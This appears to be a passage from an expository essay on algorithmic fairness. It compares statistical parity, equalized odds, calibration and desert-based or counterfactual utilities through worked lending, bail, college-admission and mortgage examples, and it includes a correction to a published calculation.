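Matsui Smola and Smola use the same identity, for distributions of scores, to derive several impossibility results. To apply it to statistical parity, let u = 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. If equalized odds holds, the first two parts are zero, and the gap in approval rates is the difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate). For the lender, this gap is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. When base rates differ, this gap is zero only if good and bad borrowers are equally likely to get a loan.

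Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) also conclude in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that only a random classifier satisfies both measures when base rates are unequal. In their invented example, a bank screens mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom would. One policy selects 30% of each group and 70% of the good borrowers in each, so it meets statistical parity and equal opportunity. But it selects 10% of the bad borrowers among the experienced workers and 26% among the young. If everyone selected got a mortgage, and we used our earlier utilities of 10 and −5, experienced workers would gain 2.0 on average and young workers would lose 0.45.

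Equalized odds and predictive parity conflict because of how repayments and defaults among approved applicants depend on the base rate:

repaid loans ÷ defaults = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [true positive rate ÷ false positive rate]

The lender's true positive rate is four times its false positive rate in both groups. Group A has 1.5 good borrowers for each bad one, so the lender makes 1.5 × 4 = 6 loans that are repaid for each one that defaults. Group B has 0.43 good borrowers for each bad one, so the lender makes only 0.43 × 4 = 1.7. Matsui Smola and Smola give the exact exceptions to Chouldechova's theorem. The two measures can both hold with unequal base rates only if the lender approves no good borrowers or no bad ones.

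The conflict with calibration takes two lines to prove. If scores are calibrated in the stricter sense, each group's average score equals its base rate, so the average is 0.6 in group A and 0.3 in group B. This already rules out giving both groups the same distribution of scores. Now suppose that good borrowers have the same average score, g, in both groups, and that bad borrowers have the same average score, b. Then

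0.6g + 0.4b = 0.6 and 0.3g + 0.7b = 0.3

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives g − b = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, every good borrower must score 1 and every bad borrower 0, so the score predicts perfectly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan first proved this.

Relaxing equalized odds does little to make it compatible with calibration. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss et al., 2017) requires only a weighted sum of the two error rates to match across groups, so that one kind of error can offset the other, but still finds it problematic to require calibration as well. In practice, its method amounts to replacing a randomly chosen subset of a model's predictions.

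In many real systems, applying one cutoff to everyone can conflict with even a single fairness measure. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, considers a lender that uses one cutoff. Camp assumes that the score is calibrated across groups, that higher scores mean higher repayment rates, and that the ratio of group A's members to group B's at each score never falls as the score rises. Camp proves that the group with the higher base rate then has a higher approval rate, true positive rate and false positive rate, unless the cutoff approves everyone or no one.

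Camp also shows how large some of the differences must be. With base rates of 60% and 30%, either good borrowers in group B are rejected at least twice as often as those in group A, or bad borrowers in group A are approved at least 1.75 times as often as those in group B, or both. Our lender has equal error rates, so its decisions can't come from a single cutoff on such a score. COMPAS scores approximately fit Camp's conditions, and the corresponding bounds hold at the cutoff ProPublica used.

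*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a numerical example that applies one cutoff on a calibrated score to two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. The share of positive predictions that are correct is similar in the two groups, at 73.1% and 68.5%. But the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. If the score were used to approve loans, the lender would reject more than half of the people in the second group who would have repaid.

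None of this means that every gap has to be large. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that the gap in approval rates plus the larger gap in error rates must be at least

difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

for each group's own rates. To keep good borrowers' chances 60 points above bad borrowers', a lender facing our two groups must accept gaps that add up to at least 18 points. Our lender puts all 18 into approval rates. With smaller differences in base rates, the minimum is smaller too. Matsui Smola and Smola's datasets have base-rate differences of 19.9 points for men and women in census income data, 13.2 for Black and white defendants in COMPAS, and 8.6 for white and non-white respondents in Californian income data. If a system separated good outcomes from bad ones by 50 points, the gaps would have to add up to at least 10, 6.6 and 4.3 points respectively.

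This helps explain the more optimistic findings in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), which describes a study of 18 real datasets. When the researchers allowed small disparities, they found many models that were approximately fair by measures that can't all be satisfied exactly at the same time.

A lender can also satisfy two conflicting measures by applying them to different outputs. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Reich and Vijaykumar require calibration of the scores and equal error rates of the yes-or-no decisions based on them. Both can hold even when base rates differ, but the decisions can't also satisfy predictive parity, apart from the exceptions above. Since the decisions come from a single cutoff, the scores can't have the steadily rising ratio that Camp describes.

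Matsui Smola and Smola's main theorem applies even when base rates are equal. For utilities of the form u(d, y), three zero gaps are enough to rule out any other gap. But utility may also depend on features such as income or savings, which can take infinitely many values. In that case, no finite list of zero gaps is enough, because some function outside the list still has a gap if the groups' features are distributed differently. On real data, a limited number of tests can still detect most of the difference between groups. Using the most informative tests first, Matsui Smola and Smola needed 12 to detect 90% of the squared difference in the census income data, 2 in the COMPAS data and 30 in the Californian data.

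## Which utility is compared: actual, deserved or counterfactual

The lender rejected 32 applicants in group A and 56 in group B who would have defaulted. Our calculations have mostly given these people a utility of 0, because they got no loan. One could also say that they got what they deserved, or that the lender benefited them by keeping them out of a debt they couldn't repay. The utility in a welfare comparison can therefore be what people get, what they get minus what they deserve, or what they get compared with what another decision would have given them. For this lender, the choice changes the size of the gap between the groups and which group is better off.

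### Subtracting what people deserve

In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Loi, Gummadi and Krause define a person's *advantage* from a decision as

advantage = actual utility − effort-based utility

Effort-based utility is what a person should receive given only the things we can hold them accountable for. If an employer sets pay by algorithm, an employee's effort-based utility might be the salary that their education and experience justify. An overpaid employee has a positive advantage and an underpaid one a negative advantage. The word "effort" comes from economics, and here it covers everything that can justify inequality, including talent. Everything else, such as race or gender, is called *circumstance*.

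Fairness then requires that people with the same effort-based utility have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their circumstances. These prospects are whole probability distributions. When only two levels of utility are possible, as with a yes-or-no decision among people who deserve the same, equal averages guarantee equal distributions. With salaries they don't, as we saw when everyone in group A earned $50,000 and group B was split between $40,000 and $60,000. (Inequality inside groups gets its own section later.)

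### Equal opportunity according to Rawls and Roemer

The idea of separating effort from circumstance comes from the literature on equality of opportunity. *Formal* equality of opportunity requires only that positions be open to everyone and go to the best qualified. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) gives the standard objection, that people may not be responsible for whether they could obtain the qualifications. The philosopher John Rawls therefore required that people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, regardless of family background, which would take massive redistribution to achieve.

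If women have had less access to education, a woman's five years of schooling may reflect more effort than a man's. The economist John Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's rank among people in the same circumstances. This approach is called luck egalitarian because it aims to cancel the effects of luck.

Heidari, Loi and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have 5 years of education, Anna has 3 and Ben has 7. The Rawlsian version requires Alice and Bob to have the same job prospects. Roemer's version requires Alice to have the same prospects as Ben, because each ranks first within their gender, and Anna to have the same prospects as Bob. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice despite having the same education.

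Of the two versions, only Roemer's guarantees that groups have equal average welfare. Suppose an applicant's chance of a good job is 10% for each year of education. This satisfies the Rawlsian version, but the women's chances average 40% and the men's 60%. In Roemer's version, every group has the same share of its members at each rank, so if prospects are equal at every rank, the groups' averages are equal too.

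### Four fairness measures as claims about desert

Heidari, Loi and colleagues show that four group fairness measures follow from different assumptions about actual and effort-based utility. Two of them need a word of explanation. Accuracy parity requires the same share of wrong predictions in each group. Predictive value parity extends predictive parity to rejected applicants, so that the share who would have repaid must also be the same. If we treat an approval as a prediction that the applicant will repay, the assumptions give each of our lender's applicants the following advantage:

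| Measure | Actual utility | Effort-based utility | Approved, would repay | Approved, would default | Rejected, would repay | Rejected, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy parity | 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one | 0 for everyone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Statistical parity | 1 if approved | 1 for everyone | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Equalized odds | 1 if approved | 1 if they would repay | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
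| Predictive value parity | 1 if they would repay | 1 if approved | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

**Accuracy parity** treats every error as the same benefit, including the rejection of a good borrower. Heidari, Loi and colleagues consider this a fundamental ethical problem. For example, the lender satisfies accuracy parity because it makes 20 errors per 100 applicants in each group. But 12 of the 20 errors in group A are rejections of good borrowers, compared with 6 in group B.

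**Statistical parity** assumes that everyone deserves the same, so every rejection is an equal loss. In the paper's example, all patients deserve the right decision about an invasive examination, which sick patients should have and healthy ones should avoid. This example doesn't fit the measure, because if utility depends on whether the decision is right, equal expected utility requires equal accuracy, and the groups' examination rates can differ.

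**Equalized odds** assumes that people deserve a loan if and only if they would repay it. A lender that predicted perfectly would give nobody any advantage, so only its errors matter. Heidari, Loi and colleagues warn that past injustice may affect who can repay, in which case repayment is a poor guide to what people deserve. Also, a loan that ends in default counts as an undeserved gain of 1, although it may leave the borrower worse off.

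**Predictive value parity** swaps the roles of decision and outcome, which also reverses the signs. A good borrower whom the lender rejects then has an advantage of 1, as if rejection were a benefit. This makes no sense for loans, but it does for an online course in which software predicts whether each student will pass a hard oral exam. Students use the prediction to decide when to take the exam, and those who fail must wait a year to try again. The prediction is based on how each student has studied, and it has no value in itself, whereas passing does. It is therefore plausible that students with the same prediction are equally deserving and should have the same chance of passing.

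Heidari, Loi and colleagues classify predictive value parity as luck egalitarian, because what people deserve depends on the model's predictions. The classification works only if everyone with the same prediction has the same rank. Roemer ranks people by percentile within their group, which gives a different result. He would count the median applicants in groups A and B as equally deserving, but the lender approves the top 56% of group A and the top 38% of group B, so it approves the first applicant and rejects the second.

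On this account, the conflict between equalized odds and predictive value parity is a conflict between moral assumptions. Heidari, Loi and colleagues argue that usually at most one is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to demand both measures. This argument helps when the setting clearly favours one assumption, but not if someone thinks that both outcomes and predicted risks bear on what people deserve.

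### When the subtraction matters

In all four cases, we could leave out the subtraction and get the same measure. We compare only people who deserve the same amount, and subtracting the same number from everyone doesn't change whether their prospects are equal. Desert matters here because it determines who is compared with whom, as does Baumann and colleagues' claim differentiator.

The subtraction does matter when we average over whole groups. Heidari, Loi and colleagues propose measuring the average advantage of the worst-off group, and suggest maximizing it while limiting the model's prediction error. They tested this on a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 American communities. A standard method quickly removed the differences in prediction errors between mostly white and mostly non-white communities, but it left the worse-off group with very low average utility. Their method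 raised that average and allowed larger differences in errors. They made up the utility functions for the illustration, so the experiment shows that equalizing errors can leave a group badly off, but not how often it does.

Any such measure needs someone to decide what counts as effort. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists, economists and legal experts, acknowledges that the line between effort and circumstance can be hard to draw in practice. Roemer proposed that each society draw it democratically. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) tries to measure effort directly, by multiplying a person's progress over time by the disadvantage they had to overcome, such as childhood poverty. If two people improve their finances by the same amount, the one who grew up poor counts as having made more effort. In an experiment, the emphasis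 on progress matched lay people's views of fairness in criminal justice and personal finance, but the experiment didn't validate the weight given to disadvantage.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019), in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, replace effort with a broader category, the features that justify unequal outcomes in a given setting. A decision rule is unfair if people who are equal in those features have different prospects of benefit or harm depending on morally arbitrary traits. *Fair Equality of Chances* derives equalized odds and predictive value parity from this principle, and *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (2022) extends it to statistical parity.

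### What another decision would have done

We have assumed so far that the decision doesn't affect the outcome y: each applicant either would repay a loan or wouldn't. In other settings the decision can change the outcome. *Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* adapts an example by Imai and Jiang in which a judge decides whether to detain or release each of 1,000 people convicted of crimes. Some people reoffend only if they are detained, and others only if they are released:

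| Type | Reoffends if released? | Reoffends if detained? | Minority group: released | Majority group: released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 20 of 60 | 20 of 40 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 10 of 90 | 80 of 160 |
| Dangerous | Yes | Yes | 30 of 150 | 20 of 100 |

Equal opportunity compares release rates among the people who did not reoffend. They are the safe people, the backlash people whom the judge released, and the preventable people whom the judge detained. The judge released 180 of the 300 such people in each group, or 60%, and so satisfies equal opportunity.

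But the judge detained 40 backlash people in the minority group and only 20 in the majority group. Detention caused all of them to reoffend, so the prediction that they were dangerous came true. Reoffending also removed them from the comparison, which therefore didn't reveal the judge's mistake.

Blandin and Kash prevent this by changing who counts as qualified. Their framework has one utility function for the benefit to the individual and another for the cost to the decision-maker. An outcome is good for the individual if the benefit reaches a minimum threshold, and good for the decision-maker if the cost does not exceed a maximum. A person is qualified if some available decision rule would produce a good outcome for both. Fairness then requires that qualified people in each group have the same chance of a good outcome for themselves.

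Here the individual wants to be released and the judge wants no reoffending, so the qualified people are those who would not reoffend if released, namely the safe and backlash types. The judge released 180 of 260 such people in the minority group (69.2%) and 180 of 240 in the majority group (75%), so the unfairness is now visible. When decisions can't affect outcomes and a favourable decision is always good for the individual, the new definition reduces to ordinary equal opportunity.

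This definition uses counterfactuals to determine *whom* to compare, but it still compares their actual benefits. Its main difficulty is that nobody can observe a person's type. We never find out whether a detained person would have reoffended if released, so we have to estimate the counts in the table. Blandin and Kash suggest using causal inference methods for this.

### Thresholds instead of averages

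Blandin and Kash also offer a version that compares average benefit, but they prefer to compare the chance of reaching a threshold, because a few extreme values can dominate an average. A threshold also separates how a decision affects people from what outcome is acceptable. For example, two cities could both measure welfare by income but set different minimum incomes.

Comparing these chances is still a comparison of expected utility, as it was with the $45,000 people needed to get by in our salary example. However, a threshold doesn't account for how far above or below it people are, and the comparison depends a lot on where it is set. With our utilities of 10 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default and 0 for a rejection, only a default is a bad outcome if the threshold is 0, so 92% of group A and 86% of group B do well enough. If the threshold is 10, only a repaid loan is good enough, and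 the figures are 48% and 24%.

*Generalizing Group Fairness in Machine Learning via Utilities* compares six algorithms on 1,000 German loan records, using a threshold that counts every outcome except default as good. The dataset assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good borrower and 5 to approving a bad one, and Blandin and Kash assume that applicants bear the same costs as the lender. By the standard fairness measures, a lender seemed to face a trade-off between low costs and fairness to men and women, but by the threshold measure, the algorithms with lower costs were also fairer.

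This result depends heavily on the choice of utilities. Benefit is defined as the opposite of the lender's cost, so avoiding defaults lowers the cost and raises the benefit. Every rejection also counts as a good outcome, even for a good borrower, so a lender that rejected everyone would get a perfect fairness score.

### One rejected applicant

The next table gives the utility of each kind of applicant in three ways, including the rejected applicant who would have defaulted. The second column assumes that good borrowers deserve 10 and bad borrowers 0. The third is the person's actual utility minus what they would have got under the opposite decision. This simple form of counterfactual utility differs from Blandin and Kash's definition, which compares actual benefits.

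| | Actual utility | Minus what they deserve | Minus the result of the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Approved, would default | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Rejected, would repay | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Rejected, would default | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Group A average | 4.4 | −1.6 | 4.8 |
| Group B average | 1.7 | −1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gap (A − B) | 2.7 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

Our applicant has an actual utility of 0, the same as a good borrower who was wrongly rejected. If we subtract the utility each person deserves, the applicant still has 0 but the good borrower has −10. Group B then comes out slightly ahead, because group A has twice as many good borrowers and so deserves 3 more on average, which is more than the original gap of 2.7. Anyone who thinks an earlier injustice caused the difference in repayment should reject this subtraction. If everyone deserves the same, the gap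 goes back to 2.7.

Compared with being accepted, our rejected applicant gains 5 by avoiding a default. Group B has more such applicants, so the gap between the groups shrinks to 0.9. But these gains are a poor measure of how well people fare. If defaulting became four times as harmful, each rejected bad borrower would gain 20 instead of 5, although nothing in their lives would have changed.

Blandin and Kash's own definition can treat this applicant in several ways. If a good outcome means getting a loan, and a default costs the lender too much, the applicant isn't qualified and is left out of the comparison. If a good outcome means not defaulting, the applicant is qualified and has had a good outcome.

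The applicant could also be qualified and have done badly if the lender had better options than a loan now or no loan at all. In another example from Blandin and Kash, people can apply for a loan twice. "Prime" applicants repay the first loan with a probability of 70% and the second with 80%. For "subprime" applicants, the probabilities are 60% and 70%. A repaid loan is worth 2 to the applicant and a default −1. Two thirds of the minority group are subprime, compared with one third of the majority group. A lender that lends only to prime applicants treats all of them alike, so it is fair under an earlier definition based on the first application. But the lender could also lend to subprime applicants the second time they apply, which would give them an expected benefit of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 at an acceptable cost to itself. If applicants need an expected benefit of at least 1 to count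 as having done well, everyone is therefore qualified. The lender is then unfair, because only a third of the minority group reaches that threshold, compared with two thirds of the majority.

This verdict also depends on the threshold. If the threshold were 2 instead of 1, no policy could benefit subprime applicants enough at an acceptable cost to the lender. These applicants would no longer be qualified, so the same lender would count as fair.

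*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, a standard utility function can recommend the same decisions as one extended from counterfactual utility. Counterfactual utility can still matter for measuring welfare gaps, because a gap depends on the utilities themselves, and two utility functions that recommend the same decisions can produce different gaps.

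### Applying the framework to generative AI

Generative AI systems produce text or images instead of yes-or-no decisions, so it is less clear who benefits from an output and by how much. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, adapt fair equality of chances to these systems. They ask anyone designing a fairness test to specify three things:

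- the harm or benefit that the test measures
- the *morally arbitrary* factors, such as race, that should make no difference to it
- the *morally decisive* factors, such as need or merit, that can justify a difference

The condition for fairness is the same as before, except that the decisive factors replace effort. But Truong and colleagues take no position on whether anyone morally deserves anything.

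Truong and colleagues use the framework to examine three popular tests for stereotypes in generated text. The first counts the words that mark a group as different from a supposedly dominant one. The second has a model complete the same sentence about, for example, a baker and an accountant, and compares how positive the results are. The third scores the emotional associations of words using a list rated by psychologists. None of the tests includes any decisive factors, so all three make the assumption behind statistical parity, that every group warrants the same treatment. Truong and colleagues object that a less positive completion for one occupation may simply reflect its worse pay or longer hours.

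The tests also measure harm on different scales, such as word counts and sentiment scores, so one result can't be subtracted from another. None has a threshold for when a difference is serious. Without a common utility scale, the framework can help identify a test's moral assumptions, but it can't produce a welfare gap like the one in the lender example.

Separating arbitrary from decisive factors is no easier here than separating circumstance from effort. A paid subscription might justify better service, but poorer people are less likely to have one. Truong and colleagues recommend either reducing such correlations or setting a justifiable threshold for when the factor counts as decisive, and they want affected communities involved in these choices. Data alone can't show which factors are decisive. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) considers whether the people a model depicts in an occupation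 should match the real workforce. It rejects the workforce's actual make-up as a target, partly because the figures don't separate morally decisive causes from arbitrary ones.

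## When the assumed utilities are wrong

Statistical parity assumes that a loan is equally good for everyone who gets it, and equal opportunity counts only the loans that people repay. If loans affect people differently, a measure can show no gap while one group does much worse than the other. Making a lender satisfy the measure may even harm that group further. Ben-Porat and colleagues use the term *mismatch* for the difference between the utility a regulator assumes and the underlying utility, which describes how people actually fare. They think some mismatch is unavoidable, because a loan's value depends on private facts such as why the borrower needs it and where else they could get the money.

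### How equal opportunity can take loans away

Their main example has a bank that earns 1 on each repaid loan and loses 2 on each default, so it lends only to people whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. Call the two groups C and D, and give each 84 applicants, which keeps the numbers whole. The bank can sort applicants into three types but can't tell who within a type will repay:

| | Group C | Group D |
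|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 28 applicants, 21 would repay | 28 applicants, 28 would repay |
| Type 2 | 28 applicants, 21 would repay | 28 applicants, none would repay |
| Type 3 | 28 applicants, 7 would repay | 28 applicants, none would repay |

Without constraints, the bank approves types 1 and 2 in group C and type 1 in group D. Group C gets 56 loans and group D gets 28, for approval rates of 2/3 and 1/3. If a loan really is worth the same to everybody, including people who default, group D is worse off than group C.

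The regulator doesn't know this and requires equal opportunity. By that measure group D is *ahead*, because all 28 of its good borrowers get loans, compared with 42 of the 49 in group C (6/7). The bank has two ways to close the gap:

- **Raise group C's rate to 100%.** The bank would have to lend to everyone of type 3. It would gain 7 from the repaid loans and lose 42 on the 21 defaults, so this costs it 35.
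- **Lower group D's rate to 6/7.** The bank only has to turn away 4 of the 28 good borrowers in group D, at a cost of 4.

The bank chooses the second option, which makes equal opportunity hold exactly. Group D now gets 24 loans instead of 28, so its approval rate falls from 1/3 to 2/7. Group C gets the same loans as before, so the difference in approval rates grows from 33 to 38 percentage points. The bank also loses money, so nobody gains from the change.

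The example doesn't depend on the odd assumption that defaulting is as good as repaying. If a repaid loan is worth 10 and a default −5, the utilities we used for our own lender, group C averages 4.2 and group D averages 3.3 before the regulator steps in. Equal opportunity lowers group D's average to 2.9. Group D starts out worse off as long as a default does less harm than a repaid loan does good.

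### When a constraint helps despite the mismatch

A regulator doesn't need to know the underlying utilities exactly to avoid this. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if the assumed and underlying utilities agree on which group is worse off under the bank's unconstrained decisions, equalizing assumed welfare cannot lower that group's actual welfare. This is their Theorem 4. It relies on a lemma about what a revenue-maximizing bank does when it has to equalize welfare:

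1. For each level of assumed welfare that the bank could give a group, there is a most profitable way to provide it. The profit is highest at the level the bank would choose without regulation, and it falls at least as steeply with each further step away from there.
2. The bank now has to pick one level for both groups. It picks one between the two levels it would have chosen freely. Below both of them, it could earn more by raising welfare in both groups, and above both, by lowering it.
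3. The group with less assumed welfare therefore moves up or stays where it is, and the other group moves down or stays.
4. To raise the first group's welfare as cheaply as possible, the bank keeps all the profitable loans it was already making and adds those that cost it least per unit of assumed welfare. Nobody in that group loses a loan.

Steps 3 and 4 make up Lemma 5. Theorem 4 then follows because the group keeps all its old loans and may get new ones, so its actual welfare can't fall if the new loans do no harm on average.

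If the regulator is wrong about which group is worse off, the group that is actually worse off becomes even worse off, as group D did. The regulator can avoid this even when its estimate of a loan's value is quite wrong, as long as it correctly identifies the worse-off group.

"Can't fall" is weaker than "will rise". Suppose the regulator had known the true utilities in the example and required equal approval rates. The bank would lose 56 by approving another 28 people in group D, all of whom would default, but only 7 by cutting group C's loans from 56 to 28. It would therefore cut group C's loans, which would make group C worse off and group D no better off. Knowing the true utilities therefore doesn't ensure that equality is beneficial.

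How wrong can the regulator be about the amounts? Corollary 6 gives a test. Suppose that for every kind of borrower the true value of a loan is between 1/α and α times the assumed value. If one group's assumed welfare is more than α² times the other's, the two utility functions must agree on who is worse off. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

worse-off group's actual welfare ≤ α × its assumed welfare < (1/α) × the other group's assumed welfare ≤ the other group's actual welfare

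Our original lender approved 56% of group A and 38% of group B. If these were its unconstrained choices and the regulator assumed every loan is worth 1, group A's assumed welfare would be 1.47 times group B's. An error factor of 1.2 passes the test, since 1.2² = 1.44, but a factor of 1.25 doesn't. To pass, the regulator would have to know what a loan is worth to each kind of borrower to within about 20%, which is a demanding standard. Failing the test doesn't mean the constraint does harm, though. In the example with groups C and D, no value of α is large enough, because the regulator assumes a loan to a bad borrower is worth 0 when it is really worth 1.

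### What the guarantee assumes about the lender

Theorem 4 holds only if the lender maximizes revenue, because in this model the lender's interest in profit protects the disadvantaged group's existing loans. A lender with other aims could equalize welfare by lending to nobody, which would leave that group worse off whatever the regulator assumed.

The lender also has to be free to use a different cutoff for each group. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) note in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that this may face legal challenges. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that both groups and the bank can lose out if a regulator forbids the bank to look at group membership. Suppose each group is split evenly between two types of applicant. In one group, the first type repays with a probability of 2/3 and the second with a probability of 1/3, while in the other group these probabilities are reversed.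 A bank that needs a 60% chance of repayment would approve half of each group. If it can't see which group people belong to, every applicant has a 50% chance of repaying as far as it can tell, so it approves nobody. Such reversals occur in real data. For example, having children is associated with more time at work for men and less for women.

Predictive parity falls outside the theorem for a different reason. It can be expressed as a gap in whole-group welfare only by rescaling utilities by a factor that changes with the lender's decisions, and Lemma 5 applies only to a fixed utility function. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* gives an example with the COMPAS data, where the decision is whether to detain a defendant. Requiring predictive parity or equal false omission rates led, with one exception, to a lower risk threshold for non-white defendants, so that a *larger* share of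 them was detained. In some cases the best policy under the constraint was to release almost all white defendants or detain almost all non-white ones. Predictive parity can have this effect because, if the people detained in one group are more likely to reoffend than those detained in the other, a court can equalize the two reoffending rates by also detaining lower-risk people from the first group.

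Finally, Theorem 4 assumes that a loan has a non-negative expected utility for every kind of borrower, where rejection has a utility of 0. Ben-Porat and colleagues defend this by arguing that rational people wouldn't apply for loans they expected to harm them. Although they say their results hold without this assumption, the last step of the proof depends on it, and the theorem fails for the cancer drug discussed at the end of this section.

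### Small differences in rates and large differences in welfare

A regulator can also measure the right thing but tolerate too large a difference. Estimated rates are never exactly equal, so a rule has to allow some small difference, ε, and a system that stays within it is called ε-fair. But Fadina and Schmidt prove that any difference in the groups' shares, however small, allows an arbitrarily large welfare gap under some utility function.

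To prove this, we pick a cell of the table where the groups' shares differ and set the utility of every other cell to 0. If 48.0% of one group and 47.9% of the other get a loan and repay it, the difference is 0.001. We can then produce a gap of 1,000 in expected utility by setting the utility of a repaid loan to one million.

Fadina and Schmidt describe such systems as potentially "maximally unfair", which overstates the result. The proof relies on utilities chosen after the difference in rates is known. With any fixed utility function, the gap in expected utility shrinks in proportion to the differences in the groups' shares. The result does rule out a tolerance that is safe for every kind of decision, since a one-point difference in who gets a liver transplant matters much more than a one-point difference in who gets a discount voucher.

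Their upper bound, which we applied to the lender earlier, is more useful in practice. It comes from writing the gap as the sum of three products:

| Difference between the groups in | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Share approved who would succeed | u(1,1) − u(1,0) |
| Share rejected who would fail | u(0,0) − u(0,1) |
| Share approved | u(1,0) − u(0,1) |

If the probability differences are at most ε and the utility differences at most K, the gap is at most 3εK. With ε = 0.01 and K = 230,000, a figure from the next example, the gap could be as large as 6,900. To keep it below 1,000, a regulator would need all three probability differences to be under about 0.15 percentage points.

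The word "all" matters because statistical parity controls only the last row of the table. A system can satisfy statistical parity perfectly and still have a large difference in the first row.

### Equal admission to college

This happens in Fadina and Schmidt's college example. A college admits 80% of applicants from a standard group and 80% from a protected group. Of those admitted, 90% of the standard group complete their degrees, compared with 70% of the protected group. A completed degree is worth 170,000, an illustrative figure based on research into what college is worth financially. Dropping out and being rejected are both worth 0. Then:

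- Standard group: 0.80 × 0.90 × 170,000 = 122,400
- Protected group: 0.80 × 0.70 × 170,000 = 95,200

Statistical parity holds, but the gap in expected utility between the groups is 27,200 per applicant. The assumed utility is wrong because it treats admission, rather than the degree, as the benefit.

Admitting more of the protected group would narrow the gap but not close it. Even if the college admitted all of them, their average would be 0.70 × 170,000 = 119,000, still 3,400 short. Closing the gap through admissions alone would take an admission rate of 103%, so Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college also has to improve completion rates.

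If anything, 3,400 is too low. The calculation assumes that the extra students would graduate at the same rate as those already admitted, but a college that can predict success at all would have admitted the students most likely to graduate first. Dropping out also usually costs students money. If it leaves them with 60,000 of debt, the gap under equal admission rises to 36,800. Admitting the whole protected group then leaves a gap of 16,600, because more of them would take on debt without getting a degree.

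When the number of places is fixed, however, every extra place for one group comes from the other. Suppose, ignoring debt again, that there are 1,000 places for 1,250 applicants, 250 of whom are from the protected group. The groups then have equal average welfare, about 115,800, when the college admits about 97.3% of the protected group and 75.7% of the standard group. The protected group has gained 20,600 per applicant and the standard group has lost 6,600.

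### A correction to the mortgage example

Because of a calculation mistake in their second example, Fadina and Schmidt conclude that a bank can make a disadvantaged group better off by approving *fewer* of its members.

The example is a mortgage on a house that costs 300,000. After ten years, a borrower who repays has a utility of 310,000 and one who defaults has 160,000. A rejected applicant, who rents instead, has 190,000. The bank approves 80% of each group. In the standard group 95% of approved applicants repay, and in the protected group 90% do. Average utility is therefore

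- Standard group: 0.76 × 310,000 + 0.04 × 160,000 + 0.20 × 190,000 = 280,000
- Protected group: 0.72 × 310,000 + 0.08 × 160,000 + 0.20 × 190,000 = 274,000

So far this agrees with their gap of 6,000. They then look for the approval rate p that would close it, using the formula

gap = 150,000 × (0.76 − share of the protected group approved and repaying) − 30,000 × (0.80 − p)

They leave the share approved and repaying at 0.72, so the first term stays at 6,000. The second term has to cancel it, which gives p = 0.60. But if the bank approves only 60% of the group, 72% of the group can't be both approved and repaying. When p changes, that share has to change too. If 90% of approved applicants repay, it equals 0.9p, and the protected group's average utility is

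190,000 + p × (0.9 × 310,000 + 0.1 × 160,000 − 190,000) = 190,000 + 105,000p

Each approval is worth 105,000 more than a rejection on average, so approving fewer people makes the group worse off:

| Approval rate in the protected group | Average utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 253,000 | 27,000 |
| 80% | 274,000 | 6,000 |
| 85.7% | 280,000 | 0 |
| 100% | 295,000 | −15,000 |

The proposed remedy would make the gap more than four times as large. To close the gap, the bank would have to raise the approval rate to about 85.7%, or somewhat higher if the additional borrowers were less likely to repay.

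With these numbers, the bank cannot close the gap by reducing approvals, even if it rejects only the riskiest applicants. If it could identify every defaulter in advance, it would reject the 8% of the group who would have defaulted and keep the 72% who repay. The average would rise to 0.72 × 310,000 + 0.28 × 190,000 = 276,400, which is still 3,600 below the standard group. Any further cuts would take mortgages from people who would repay them, which would lower the average.

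The utilities also seem to be inconsistent. Each applicant starts with 90,000 in savings, which Fadina and Schmidt subtract from buyers' final wealth but include in renters'. If we include it for both, a borrower who repays ends up with 400,000, one who defaults with 250,000, and a renter with 190,000. Even defaulting is then better than being rejected, and an approval rate of about 83% closes the gap. Their general point, that the consequences of default matter as well as approval rates, doesn't depend on the mistaken calculation. The gap of 6,000 exists only because defaulting leaves people 150,000 worse off than repaying, so halving that loss would halve the gap.

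### Harm that comes later

A loan's effect on the borrower may become clear only when they next apply for credit. Liu and colleagues modelled a bank that lends once, after which repaying raises an applicant's credit score, defaulting lowers it, and rejection leaves it unchanged. They found that requiring equal approval rates or equal true positive rates can raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

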